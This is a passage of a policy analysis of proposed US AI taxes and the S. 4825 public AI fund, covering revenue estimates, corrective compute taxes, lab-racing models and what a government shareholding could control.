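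The fund could also sell shares. The bill says that no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares, which arguably leaves the commission free to sell some, though Axios believes the bill prohibits this. Raising $350 billion this way would mean selling 5 percent of the fund's holdings every year. After ten years, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent. The fund would also need many buyers. OpenAI cut its fundraising target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion after reassessing investor demand, according to Nairametrics.

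A third option is to borrow against the shares, though the bill gives the fund no express power to do so. If the fund borrowed $350 billion a year at 4 percent interest, it would owe about $4.2 trillion after ten years. Borrowing would work if the shares' value grew faster than the debt, but otherwise taxpayers could end up paying for the dividend.

Alaska avoids this problem because it puts oil revenue into a fund with a wide range of investments that it can sell. Even so, the fund's yearly payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. The fund holds $91 billion (Fortune, 2026), or more than $120,000 for each Alaskan, while the AI fund would hold about $21,000 for each American. Alaska's payment is still no larger than the one Sanders promises because the fund also supports the state budget, and Congress might be tempted to use an AI fund the same way.

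### What the cash taxes would raise

Representative Andrea Salinas expects her tax on data centers' electricity to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, that implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which is how much the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated that all American data centers used in 2023. If Salinas used that figure, her estimate includes small sites that her bill exempts, but it leaves out several years of growth. The laboratory projected that data centers would use 325 billion to 580 billion kilowatt-hours a year by 2028. Taxing all of that would raise $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion.

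No official revenue estimate for H.R. 10044, Representative Greg Casar's tax on tokens or AI revenue, appears to be public. A 3 percent revenue tax would raise $3 billion for every $100 billion in taxable sales. Raising the $350 billion that Sanders promises would require $11.7 trillion in taxable sales, more than a third of annual U.S. economic output.

The net gain would be smaller. A company that pays an excise tax has less left for profits and wages, so the government collects less income and payroll tax. Official forecasters usually subtract between a fifth and a quarter of an excise tax's revenue for this reason. The table leaves out that adjustment. It assumes a population of 335 million, the same number used to calculate the $1,045 estimate.

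| Source of money | Assumption | Yearly amount | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4825, as Sanders describes it | 5 percent of $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,045 |
| S. 4825, dividends only | 1 percent of $7 trillion | $70 billion | $209 |
| 3 percent revenue tax | $300 billion in taxable sales | $9 billion | $27 |
| 3 percent revenue tax | $100 billion in taxable sales | $3 billion | $9 |
| H.R. 10102, as Salinas estimates it | 1 cent on 176 billion kilowatt-hours | $1.76 billion | $5 |

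None of these amounts could replace the country's wages. Prospect notes that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. The $350 billion would cover about 3 percent of that. Prospect argues that the cost of replacing even a small part of those wages would soon exceed the wealth from an AI boom.

### The case for sharing AI's gains

Sanders mainly argues that AI companies built their products from other people's work. The findings of the U.S. Senate bill call AI "a public resource" and accuse a few oligarchs of essentially stealing the work of hundreds of millions of people. The bill's summary quotes Sam Altman acknowledging that the models learned from humanity's collective knowledge. According to Faivre and Cen, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while the 240 billion used for OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 already amounted to a few million books.

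Courts have not treated this use as a debt to the public. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which authors brought over their books, the court held that training a model on them was fair use. A tax does not require a court to recognize a debt, since Congress can tax legal activity. But such a debt would not justify setting the public's share at half, or giving nothing to writers in Kenya and Brazil, whose work also trained the models. It is also a better reason to tax a chatbot company than a maker of memory chips.

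Another argument for sharing is that the federal government relies heavily on taxing wages. An unmarried employee who earns $100,000 owes about $13,000 in income tax, and the employee and employer together pay $15,300 in payroll tax. If the employer replaces the employee with software that costs almost nothing, its profit rises by about $107,650, including its half of the payroll tax, and it owes 21 percent of that, or about $22,600. The government then collects nearly $6,000 a year less. If the employer instead pays all of its savings to an AI company that is losing money, the government may collect no corporate tax on that money from either company.

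However, the effect on the whole budget is less clear. Gordon and Patel discuss a paper by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner that models several scenarios for AI. In all of them, faster growth leaves the federal debt lower in three decades than current projections, by 39 to 49 percent of GDP. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the richest people. This weakens the claim that the government needs an AI tax to keep its revenue from collapsing, though lower debt would not itself help the workers who lose their jobs.

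### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both discussed public funds, as the bill's findings note, but neither has endorsed anything close to S. 4825. In April, OpenAI published a proposal for a fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted by AP). The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies would contribute part of the starting money, and that the fund would invest both in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI. OpenAI describes the ideas in the document, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), as "ambitious, but intentionally early and exploratory" on the page that introduces it.

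Altman later suggested a stake of 5 percent in each leading AI company, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Using The Fulcrum's estimate of $800 billion, a 5 percent yearly draw would come to $40 billion, or about $119 a person. Altman had already told Sanders that he supported public equity but not a 50 percent stake, according to Munis. Sanders told AP that people who offer 5 percent may be hoping to "buy off the public".

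The words the bill attributes to Anthropic come from *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), an Anthropic post that describes nine kinds of policy outside experts had suggested. One was a national fund that would "distribute AI-derived wealth more equitably". Anthropic listed it among policies for scenarios with dramatic job losses and cautioned that the proposals "don't necessarily represent" its own positions. The post describes the fund as a form of government investment, whereas under S. 4825 the government would take the shares without paying for them.

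In its June 2026 economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) calls for giving every American an investment account, starting now, and would let "equity in AI companies" help fund it. The accounts would build on those the federal government has begun opening for newborns. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that these can currently hold only index funds. Individuals would own the investments, so no public commission would hold half the votes.

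Anthropic's framework mentions sovereign wealth funds and taxes on tokens, compute or AI revenue only as possible policies for a future in which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Even for that case, Anthropic writes, "We are not yet ready to advocate specific policies", though it commits to paying its "fair share". Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has gone further by suggesting a 3 percent revenue tax.

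Critics doubt the companies' motives. Tech Policy Press calls OpenAI's paper a "policymercial", and Prospect suggests that the companies might use a fund to fend off regulation.

### Checks, jobs or oversight

Equal checks are simple, and $1,000 means more to a poor family than to a rich one. But a laid-off call-center worker would get the same amount as the company's owner. Equal checks also make sense only if the fund is large, since a $9 check would hardly be worth sending.

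H.R. 10044 would instead put its revenue into a trust fund for job programs. Leddy says the work would include childcare, education, health care, eldercare, housing construction, scientific research and infrastructure. A new Work Protection Administration inside the Labor Department would also get money from the fund. If each job costs $60,000 a year in wages and overhead, $3 billion pays for 50,000 jobs and $9 billion for 150,000. Even the larger number would be far too small in a recession that put millions out of work. The bill's rising tax rates would bring in more money when unemployment is high, though probably still not enough.

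A smaller program would be easier to pay for. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, whose work appears in Anthropic's 2025 post, propose retraining and other support for workers displaced by automation, at an initial cost of about $700 million a year. A 3 percent tax on $23 billion of AI sales would raise about that much. If the program had to grow, they suggest that a tax on the AI revenue of companies with very high market values could fund it.

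Government oversight of AI costs even less. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, would get only part of the $73 million that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has requested for AI. In fiscal 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the center's predecessor. A tax of 0.1 percent on $100 billion in AI sales would raise $100 million, more than the whole request, and Salinas's electricity tax would raise enough to cover the request 24 times.

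Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the AI sector would give regulators steady funding for audits, monitoring and expert staff. They also note that governments struggle to compete with private companies for AI talent, but more money would solve this only if the law allows higher salaries. S. 4825 would cap the pay of its commission's staff at a federal salary level below $200,000, even though they would help manage $7 trillion. A regulator whose funding depends on AI companies' sales would also have a reason to want those sales to grow. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by setting the agency's budget in advance and adjusting the tax rate each year to cover it, much as New York and Illinois plan to divide their costs among large developers.

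S. 4825 sets aside no money for safety testing. The fund could pay only for payments and living standards, its own management, and the commission.

Earmarking the money by law for a particular purpose does not guarantee that total spending on that purpose will rise. Suppose Congress already spends $5 billion on a job program and then adds $3 billion from an AI tax. It could cut its ordinary funding to $2 billion, leaving the program no larger than before. Under Salinas's bill, the money could go to public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup and infrastructure, so little of it might reach the people who live near data centers.

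### Taxing capital more broadly

Gordon and Patel would rather strengthen taxes on all income from capital, meaning profits, dividends and gains on investments. Federal debt is on course to rise from 101 percent of GDP to 175 percent by 2056, and even in the best AI scenario they cite, it would be near 126 percent. They doubt that any of the proposed AI taxes would raise enough to make much difference to the debt, and worry that passing one would create a "fiscal illusion" that Congress had fixed the problem. They write that debt would fall below its current share of GDP if the government taxed the capital gains from AI at the same rates as other income.

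A broader tax can raise more, partly because most of the gains from AI may go to companies that use it rather than to those that sell it. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million for AI and saves $10 million in labor. A 3 percent tax on the AI company's revenue raises $30,000, while the ordinary 21 percent corporate tax on the insurer's extra $9 million in profit raises $1.89 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that raising the corporate tax rate by one percentage point would bring in more than $10 billion a year. A 3 percent tax on $300 billion of AI sales would bring in $9 billion.

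The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a progressive research group, has a similar list of reforms. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) explains that an investment's growth is not taxed until the owner sells it. If a founder's shares rise from $1 million to $1 billion and the founder dies without selling, the heirs inherit them at the new value and nobody pays income tax on the $999 million gain. Congress could tax such gains every year or at death.

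They would also end a tax advantage for machines. A company that spends $500,000 on a machine can deduct the full amount at once, even if it repays a loan for the machine over ten years. If it spends the same amount on an employee over ten years, it deducts $50,000 a year. At the corporate rate, the company saves $105,000 in tax in the first year by buying the machine and $10,500 by employing the person.

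Leddy puts the institute on the same side as Gordon and Patel, but it differs from them on AI taxes. Wamhoff and colleagues call the broader reforms a minimum. They describe taxes on tokens and energy, and public ownership of AI companies, as further options, without recommending or rejecting them. Congress could pass both kinds of tax.

Supporters of an AI tax can reply that it ties public revenue to the growth of AI. A fast-growing developer that still loses money owes no corporate income tax, and its shareholders owe nothing on their gains until they sell. A revenue tax, however, would collect twice as much from the developer each time its sales doubled. A share fund would grow even sooner, as the companies' value rose. Congress would not have to predict how large the industry will become, or pass a new tax each time it turns out larger than expected.

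This works only if AI companies' sales keep pace with AI's effects on everyone else. If competition cut the price of AI by 90 percent and customers used five times as much, AI companies' revenue and the amount raised by the tax would both fall by half, even as AI replaced more workers. The savings would go to banks, insurers and law firms as higher profits, or to their customers as lower prices. A tax on all profits or consumption would reach these gains, but a tax on AI companies would not.

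## Could the tax make frontier AI development slower or safer?

A tax that raises little money may still be worth having if it changes what AI developers do. Sanders would rely on the public's votes as a shareholder to slow AI down. But a tax can slow a company directly by making dangerous activities more expensive.

### The corrective rate

A developer deciding how long to train a model compares what more training would earn with what it would cost. It stops when the next unit of computing would only just pay for itself. If that unit also puts other people at risk, the developer has gone too far, because the risk doesn't appear in its accounts. A corrective tax puts it there. For each unit, the tax equals the harm to others that the unit adds on average:

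*tax = increase in the probability of harm × size of the harm*

Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage to people outside the company, and another 10^26 operations of training would raise its probability by one in a million. The tax on those operations should be $10 million, the expected damage. If the computing costs $100 million and the company expects to earn $105 million from it, the company would do the training without the tax but not with it. That is the right result, because the company would have gained $5 million by exposing others to an expected loss of $10 million.

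The table changes only the probability.

| Added probability of catastrophe per 10^26 operations | Corrective tax | Computing plus tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | $101 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $110 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |

In the first row, the tax adds 1 percent to the cost of training, which developers would barely notice. In the last row, it makes training cost 11 times as much, and most training would stop. Nobody has the evidence to choose between the rows. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, and a 75 percent estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for development at full speed. Even a precise estimate of total risk would not determine the tax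 rate, which depends on how much risk one more unit of training adds. The size of the harm is just as uncertain. Ten trillion dollars is about a third of what the United States produces in a year, and there is no agreed dollar value for human extinction.

### A tax or a cap

A government could cap how much training companies do instead of taxing it. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in 1974. A tax sets a price, but regulators can't be sure how much training companies will do at that price. With a cap, the uncertainty is in how much it will cost companies to comply. If regulators knew exactly what training was worth to developers, they could get the same result either way. When they don't know, the better choice depends on how quickly harm rises with each additional unit of training.

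For example, regulators might expect a tax of $100 million per 10^26 operations to limit the industry to 10 such units a year, and know that each additional unit is worth $10 million less to developers than the one before. If every unit turns out to be worth $40 million more than regulators expected, developers would buy 14 units under the tax, but only 10 under a 10-unit cap.

If every unit does $100 million of harm, the right number of units is 14, because developers pay for the harm of each unit they buy. The cap blocks four worthwhile units, at a loss of $80 million. If the harm per unit instead rises by $70 million with each unit after the tenth, the right number is 10.5. The cap is then half a unit too low and loses $10 million, while the tax allows 3.5 units too many and loses $490 million.

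Weitzman's formula gives the advantage of a tax over a cap as *V(c − h) / 2c²*. Here *V* is the variance of the regulators' error about what training is worth, *c* is how fast the value of each additional unit of training falls, and *h* is how fast the harm from each additional unit rises. In the example, *V* is 40² and *c* is 10. The tax is $80 million better than the cap if *h* is 0 and $480 million worse if *h* is 70. The tax and the cap do equally well when *h* equals *c*.

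A tax suits electricity use because each additional kilowatt-hour usually does about as much harm as the last. With AI, the expected harm from catastrophe may rise steeply as development advances. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models AI that carries no risk of disaster while it stays below a safety threshold, which rises steadily over time. Once the leading company crosses the threshold, the risk can jump immediately. If real AI works like this, a cap just below the threshold is much safer than a tax that developers might decide to pay.

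Regulators would have to know where the threshold is. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't by itself favor either approach, because regulators who pick the wrong row of the first table will also set the cap in the wrong place. But uncertainty does favor a cap if the danger and the value of training rise together. A breakthrough that makes models far more capable would probably make training both more profitable and more dangerous. Developers would then train more under a fixed tax, just when each run had become more harmful.

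*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) offers another argument for limits, using a model in which a company learns about a technology's dangers both by using it and by waiting. In this model, a speed limit that regulators adjust as they learn more works well even if they don't know the company's preferences or how it learns.

A cap can also raise money if the government auctions permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses "Plan A", a proposal by Larsen and colleagues for countries to cap their production of robots and computing capacity. Companies would buy tradable permits, and the public would receive the money as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would have to pay before they built anything, so the charge would be harder to evade than a tax on equipment they already owned.

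*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), which aims to make AI more efficient, explains that the leading carbon markets give permits away, most commonly in proportion to a company's output. AI permits that grew with output would reward efficiency without limiting the total. Trading creates another problem, since one lab could buy everyone else's permits and use them for a single enormous training run. If each run also required a license, regulators could refuse a run no matter how many permits the lab held.

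### What the next training run would cost

The one-time share tax in S. 4825 adds no charge for later training runs. Suppose a run costs $1 billion of the company's own cash and adds $1.5 billion to its value. Without the tax, the owners gain $500 million. Once Treasury has half the company, the original owners bear half the cost and get half the benefit, so they gain $250 million. The run is still profitable for them, and this calculation is the same however dangerous the run is.

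The bill, however, also gives Treasury a free share for every share a company sells later. A company that raises the $1 billion by selling stock must therefore issue $2 billion in stock, and the training run has to add more than $2 billion in value before the existing owners gain anything. This rule taxes growth heavily, but it is a poor corrective tax because it applies equally to a dangerous training run and to a safety laboratory, and a company can avoid it by borrowing or by spending its sales revenue.

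A 3 percent revenue tax makes a new model slightly less valuable to the company that trains it, so it might prevent a training run that would barely have paid for itself. But taxes on revenue and tokens charge nothing for training or for models that a lab uses internally, which is where several incidents of 2026 occurred. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds from one leading lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. A revenue tax would give that lab a small reason to move even more of its computing from customers to research.

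The tax could also encourage secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can hold back from racing as long as each would notice if the other sped up. The longer a company can hide a new capability before deploying it, the larger the lead it can build, and the harder restraint becomes to sustain. If a company owes the tax only when it sells access, it has another reason to delay deployment.

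A tax on electricity would apply to any training done in an American data center, but at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour it would be too low to matter. If the $1 billion training run used 500 million kilowatt-hours, the tax would be $5 million.

A tax on training compute comes closest to the corrective formula. At $10 million per 10^26 operations, the tax on a run of 10^27 would be $100 million. But a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one, or more if it used extra compute to look for dangerous behavior. Congress could exempt safety research, though Gan points out that it is hard to tell apart from capability research, the work of making models more powerful, and that real safety research can also make them more powerful.

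Researchers disagree about how far regulators should rely on compute to measure risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" for a model's risk and opposes using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be a poor proxy, but argues that compute and cost thresholds may be the only workable ones until governments can evaluate AI systems well. Its main example is a requirement to register large systems, which would harm a wrongly included company far less than a tax of $1 billion per 10^26 operations.

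Developers could also respond by training more efficiently. Bornstein and Bedi argue that US chip export restrictions pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to find methods that matched leading models at a fraction of the usual computing cost. They welcome this because it saves energy. But if a compute tax had the same effect, the government would collect less money and the models would be no less dangerous.

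### When all the rivals pay

AI companies often say that they can't slow down because their rivals won't. A tax on all of them at once might solve this problem, depending on what is taxed.

Gan models three labs racing through a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on capability research. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Gan sets the numbers so that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, finish in 18 months, and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If the labs followed a common rule that maximized their joint profit, they would take 69 months and face a 6 percent risk.

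The model has no tax, but one of its variations resembles one. Each racing lab counts only a third of the damage its research could do to the three labs. If each lab had to count all of that damage, as it would under a corrective tax, the risk would fall to 33 percent. Most of the remaining gap comes from the prize, because each lab still gains by getting ahead of the other two. A tax that also charged for harm to the rest of society would be higher and would slow the labs further.

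A low tax might do nothing. When the labs are evenly matched, arriving one month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. If the prize is worth $300 billion, that month is worth about $5 billion. A lab would be unlikely to give up that month to avoid a $100 million tax.

A tax that took the same fraction of every lab's value would not change this race. Each lab picks the speed with the highest expected payoff. If the government takes half of whatever the lab ends up with, the payoff from every speed is halved, so the best speed stays the same. The same is true in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies maximize their expected profits over time. S. 4825 works much like this for labs that don't need to sell more stock.

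A tax that took more from the winner would change the race. In a version of Gan's model where the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's total value instead of half, the labs spend 8 percent of their compute on capability research, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. With three labs, this is equivalent to taxing away two-thirds of the prize and leaving the rest of their value untaxed. A windfall tax on very high profits would come closest to this, but it would work only if the labs believed a future government would collect it and if they were racing for money. A founder who wants to be first for power or fame would race as hard as before.

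These percentages depend on assumptions that Gan calls illustrative. If the risk at full speed is set to 25 percent, a common rule would reduce it to 4 percent, and the prize would explain less of the difference.

A tax that made each unit of compute more expensive could slow every lab, but slower is not always safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When compute costs more, companies buy less for both purposes. If the rivals are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely only when

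*θ > α / β*

Here *α* measures how quickly safety improves with more safety compute, *β* measures how quickly performance improves with more performance compute, and *θ* measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance rises. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a tax leads a company to halve both kinds of compute. If *θ* is 1.5, the odds that the company avoids a disaster rise by about 19 percent, because the system is less powerful and easier to control. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds fall by about 16 percent, because the loss of safety research matters more than the drop in performance.

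The case for a compute tax is therefore stronger if capability is outrunning safety, as many of the tax's supporters believe. Jensen and colleagues checked this result by computer for many combinations of numbers, but did not prove it in general. In their model, companies also make only a single decision and can't leave the race.

The tax would rarely affect rivals equally. S. 4825's rule on new shares would burden a lab that depends on investors' money, while Google could pay for training out of its advertising profits. A company with tens of billions of dollars in cash could also more easily afford a fixed charge on compute. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that this disparity could be dangerous, because players who fell behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. That finding came from exploratory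 analysis, and the players' unsafe choices put only themselves at risk.

Jensen and colleagues find that making compute somewhat cheaper for one company can reduce safety, because its rival cuts corners to keep up. Making it much cheaper improves safety, because the favored company gets far enough ahead to be careful without losing its lead. By the same logic, a tax that drove out every lab but the richest might reduce the risk of an accident, but it would also concentrate AI in fewer hands, which Sanders wants to prevent.

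If the tax applied to only some rivals, the rest could keep racing. In Gan's model, if one lab alone slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two slow only partly, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

### Lower rates for safer work

Congress could try to tax careful developers at a lower rate than careless ones. For instance, the compute tax could be $10 million per 10^26 operations, or $2 million for a developer that passed a safety audit. On a run of 10^27 operations, passing would save $80 million. A company that could make its model safe for $60 million would then do so.

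But if the company could pass the audit for $5 million without making the model much safer, it would probably do that instead. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for systems that score well on public tests of safety, fairness or privacy, and warn that companies may pass the tests without reducing the risk much. Regulators would have to keep changing the tests, and each change would shift millions of dollars in tax from one company to another.

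A refundable deposit would reward results instead. Bornstein and Bedi compare it to a bottle deposit. In Michigan, customers got their deposits back on 95 percent of bottles after the program's first year. An AI company would pay before releasing a model and get its money back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set time. The deposit would give the company a reason to prevent accidents that testing missed, but also a reason to hide them. It would have the least effect on companies that were overconfident in their models, because they would expect to get the money back. Gan cites research by Guerreiro and others that finds a similar weakness in taxes when developers disagree about the risk. No deposit a company could afford would come close to $10 trillion.

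The federal center that tests advanced models could do the certifying, but it has a small budget and would need many more staff to inspect every large training run. Private auditors could do more of the work, but they would have a reason to be lenient if developers chose and paid them. Congress could instead have Treasury assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund. Bornstein and Bedi describe a related proposal in which private bodies would certify AI companies under government oversight, and certified companies would get some protection from lawsuits over misuse of their products.

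Some of this auditing may happen anyway. Six AI and chip companies committed to hiring independent external auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. The accord doesn't require them to publish the results, as Gan points out, and Treasury would need to see those results to base a tax rate on them.

Even honest audits might achieve less than they seem to. In Gan's model, when every racing lab must spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs move compute away from customers and race faster. The risk still falls from 75 to 54 percent, but the same safety spending under a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4 percent. Research summarized by Jensen and colleagues finds that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk under certain conditions, but only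 the taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation.

A tax can also make AI safer through what it pays for, even if it doesn't slow anyone down. In Gan's paper on safety research, a regulator moves compute into safety from either customers or capability research. In one scenario, customers give up 11.5 percent of the AI services they would have received during the takeoff, and the lab does much of the extra safety work early. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. A token tax that bought computing time for safety researchers would work similarly.

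In Gan's baseline, taking compute for safety research from customers hurts them less than taking it from capability research, as long as capability research uses less than 64 percent of the lab's compute. Gan argues that a lab whose accounts show at least 73 percent going to purposes other than paying customers is past that threshold. A tax on training would then be a better way to fund safety than a tax on sales. However, the model has a single lab and no rivals, and Gan had to assume how much danger an extra month of safety research removes.

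### A fee for risk

Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat the tax as a price for doing business, or even as a "moral license" to continue. A fine seems to have had a similar effect in a well-known experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which several day-care centers in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw the extra time as a service they were buying. Late pickups did not fall back to their earlier level after the centers dropped the fine.

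In the theory of corrective taxes, a developer is sometimes right to pay the tax and carry on. If it pays $10 million to cover $10 million of expected harm and still makes a profit, it is doing more good than harm. This argument works for electricity use, where the government can spend the money on the power grid. It is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because nobody knows whether $10 million is the right figure and no payment would compensate people who had died.

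Congress can limit the problem by keeping the tax separate from the safety rules. A trucking company that pays fuel tax must still obey the speed limit. An AI law could state that paying the tax does not give a developer permission to train or release a model, or a defense if someone sues. Faivre and Cen also see taxation as a complement to other regulation, and consider some harms, such as discrimination, poorly suited to pricing.

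### A government that needs the money

A government that depends on AI revenue may also become reluctant to slow AI down. The risk is greatest with the fund in S. 4825. If regulators ordered a long pause in training, and AI companies' share prices fell by 30 percent and stayed there for a year, a family of four would lose roughly $1,250 of its yearly payment. Families would complain to Congress long before there was any evidence that the pause had prevented a disaster.

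Ownership gives the government the same reason to be careful that private shareholders already have, because an accident that ruined an AI company would wipe out the value of their shares. Supporters could cite this reason in reply, but a corrective tax is supposed to add concern for harm that doesn't affect the share price. An owner that depends on dividends has no more concern for that harm than any other investor.

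A corrective compute tax would create much less dependence. If the industry used 10^28 operations a year for training, a tax of $10 million per 10^26 operations would raise $1 billion, or about $3 a person, which few voters would fight to protect. A revenue tax would fall in between. It would create more dependence if the money paid for jobs, because those workers would then depend on AI companies' sales.

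The fund could reduce its dependence on AI companies by gradually selling its shares in them and buying shares across the whole economy. A pause in AI training would then cost the public less, but each sale would also give up some of the votes Sanders wants the public to use to slow AI down.

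## Would a public shareholding give useful control over AI companies?

Bernie Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would create an Independent Commission for Democratic AI inside the Treasury Department. The commission would vote the government's half of every covered company on the public's behalf.

### Seven commissioners

The president would appoint the seven commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, but could choose only from lists that congressional leaders draw up. Under the Senate text, the Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair, a labor representative, an AI expert and a representative of public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would supply those for the vice-chair, a privacy expert and someone who has managed a pension fund or similar institution. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve for five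 years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, if the courts upheld that limit.

Commissioners could not own stock in a covered company, have worked for one in the two years before their appointment, or take a job with one for five years after leaving.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the commission as a bipartisan body, modeled on the Federal Reserve, that would protect the fund from political pressure. The resemblance is limited. Federal Reserve governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a new president inherits most of them. The bill doesn't stagger the commissioners' terms, so if the first seven took office together, all their seats would open five years later. The minority party would have no list of its own, although its senior committee members would have a say in five of the seats. A party that held the White House and both chambers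 could give itself four seats and fill the other three with sympathetic independents.

A hostile Senate leader could also cripple the commission by not submitting the lists. The president can't nominate anyone without a list, and the bill sets no deadline for submitting one, so four of the seven seats, including the chair, could stay empty.

The commission would have to manage the fund to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would publish its shareholder votes every quarter and report each year on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company. Another clause bars commissioners from serving on those boards, so the annual report, read literally, would cover nobody. The drafters presumably meant the directors the commission would choose.

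### What half the votes can do

In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, the board of directors runs the company, while shareholders elect the directors and approve major changes such as mergers. A shareholder vote to stop a training run would usually be only advisory. To stop the run, the commission would need a majority of directors willing to give the order and to replace a chief executive who ignored it.

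A merger normally needs the support of more than half of all voting shares, so a commission with exactly half could block one but could not approve one by itself. In board elections, however, the candidates with the most votes usually win. Suppose a company has 2,000 shares, of which Treasury has 1,000, and private owners of 150 shares don't vote. The commission would cast 1,000 of the 1,850 votes, or 54 percent, and could fill every seat on the board. In a listed company with many thousands of shareholders, half the shares would therefore usually be enough to control the board.

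In a private company whose founders and investors all vote, Treasury and the private owners could tie at 1,000 votes each. Directors generally stay in office until someone replaces them, so a tie would leave the old board in charge unless a court stepped in. The largest German companies face a similar problem because workers elect half of the supervisory board. German law gives the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, a second vote to break ties. S. 4825 has no tie-breaker, though a buyback of private owners' shares could give Treasury more than half of the votes.

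The bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, which could mean the whole board, although Reason describes the number of public directors as in proportion to the government's stake. If the bill covered 60 companies and the commission filled five seats at each, it would have to find 300 people. The directors would need to be "qualified", but the bill's rules on owning AI stock and on past and future jobs apply only to commissioners.

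Shareholder votes are also a slow way to stop something dangerous. Some companies elect only a third of their directors each year, so winning a board majority could take two annual meetings. A regulator with the power to halt a training run could act the same day.

A board seat would give public directors access to information inside the company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that owners get information directly and can act before harm occurs, while regulators tend to react to it. A public director could ask for the safety tests of a model that a lab uses only internally, even though a tax on sales wouldn't apply to that model. Public directors could also stop a company from lobbying against safety laws. But directors normally have to keep what they learn confidential, and the bill does not clearly allow them to share it with safety regulators or even the commission.

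### Directors with five goals

Directors of an ordinary company must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must also consider the people its work affects and a stated public purpose. S. 4825 would instead require public directors to advance the commission's five goals. They could do so even if it conflicted with the financial interests of the company or its other owners. Nobody could sue a public director for advancing those goals, or challenge a board decision that followed this rule on the ground that it advanced them.

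For example, a board might delay a model for three months to do more safety testing, and the company's value might fall by $2 billion. Private shareholders would lose $1 billion and have little hope of recovering it in court. The fund would lose the other $1 billion, which would reduce its yearly payout by $50 million, or about 15 cents a person.

Reason objects that a company acting against its own financial interests is unlikely to stay profitable, so the fund would fail. The bill's fifth goal, financial solvency, only partly addresses this objection, because a solvent company can pay its debts but might still earn nothing for its owners.

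The clause gives directors a lot of protection and little guidance, because the bill doesn't rank the goals. If a company planned to replace 5,000 support workers with AI, a public director could cite worker welfare to oppose the plan or solvency to support it. Since almost any vote advances at least one goal, it would be hard to prove that a director had ignored the duty.

### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

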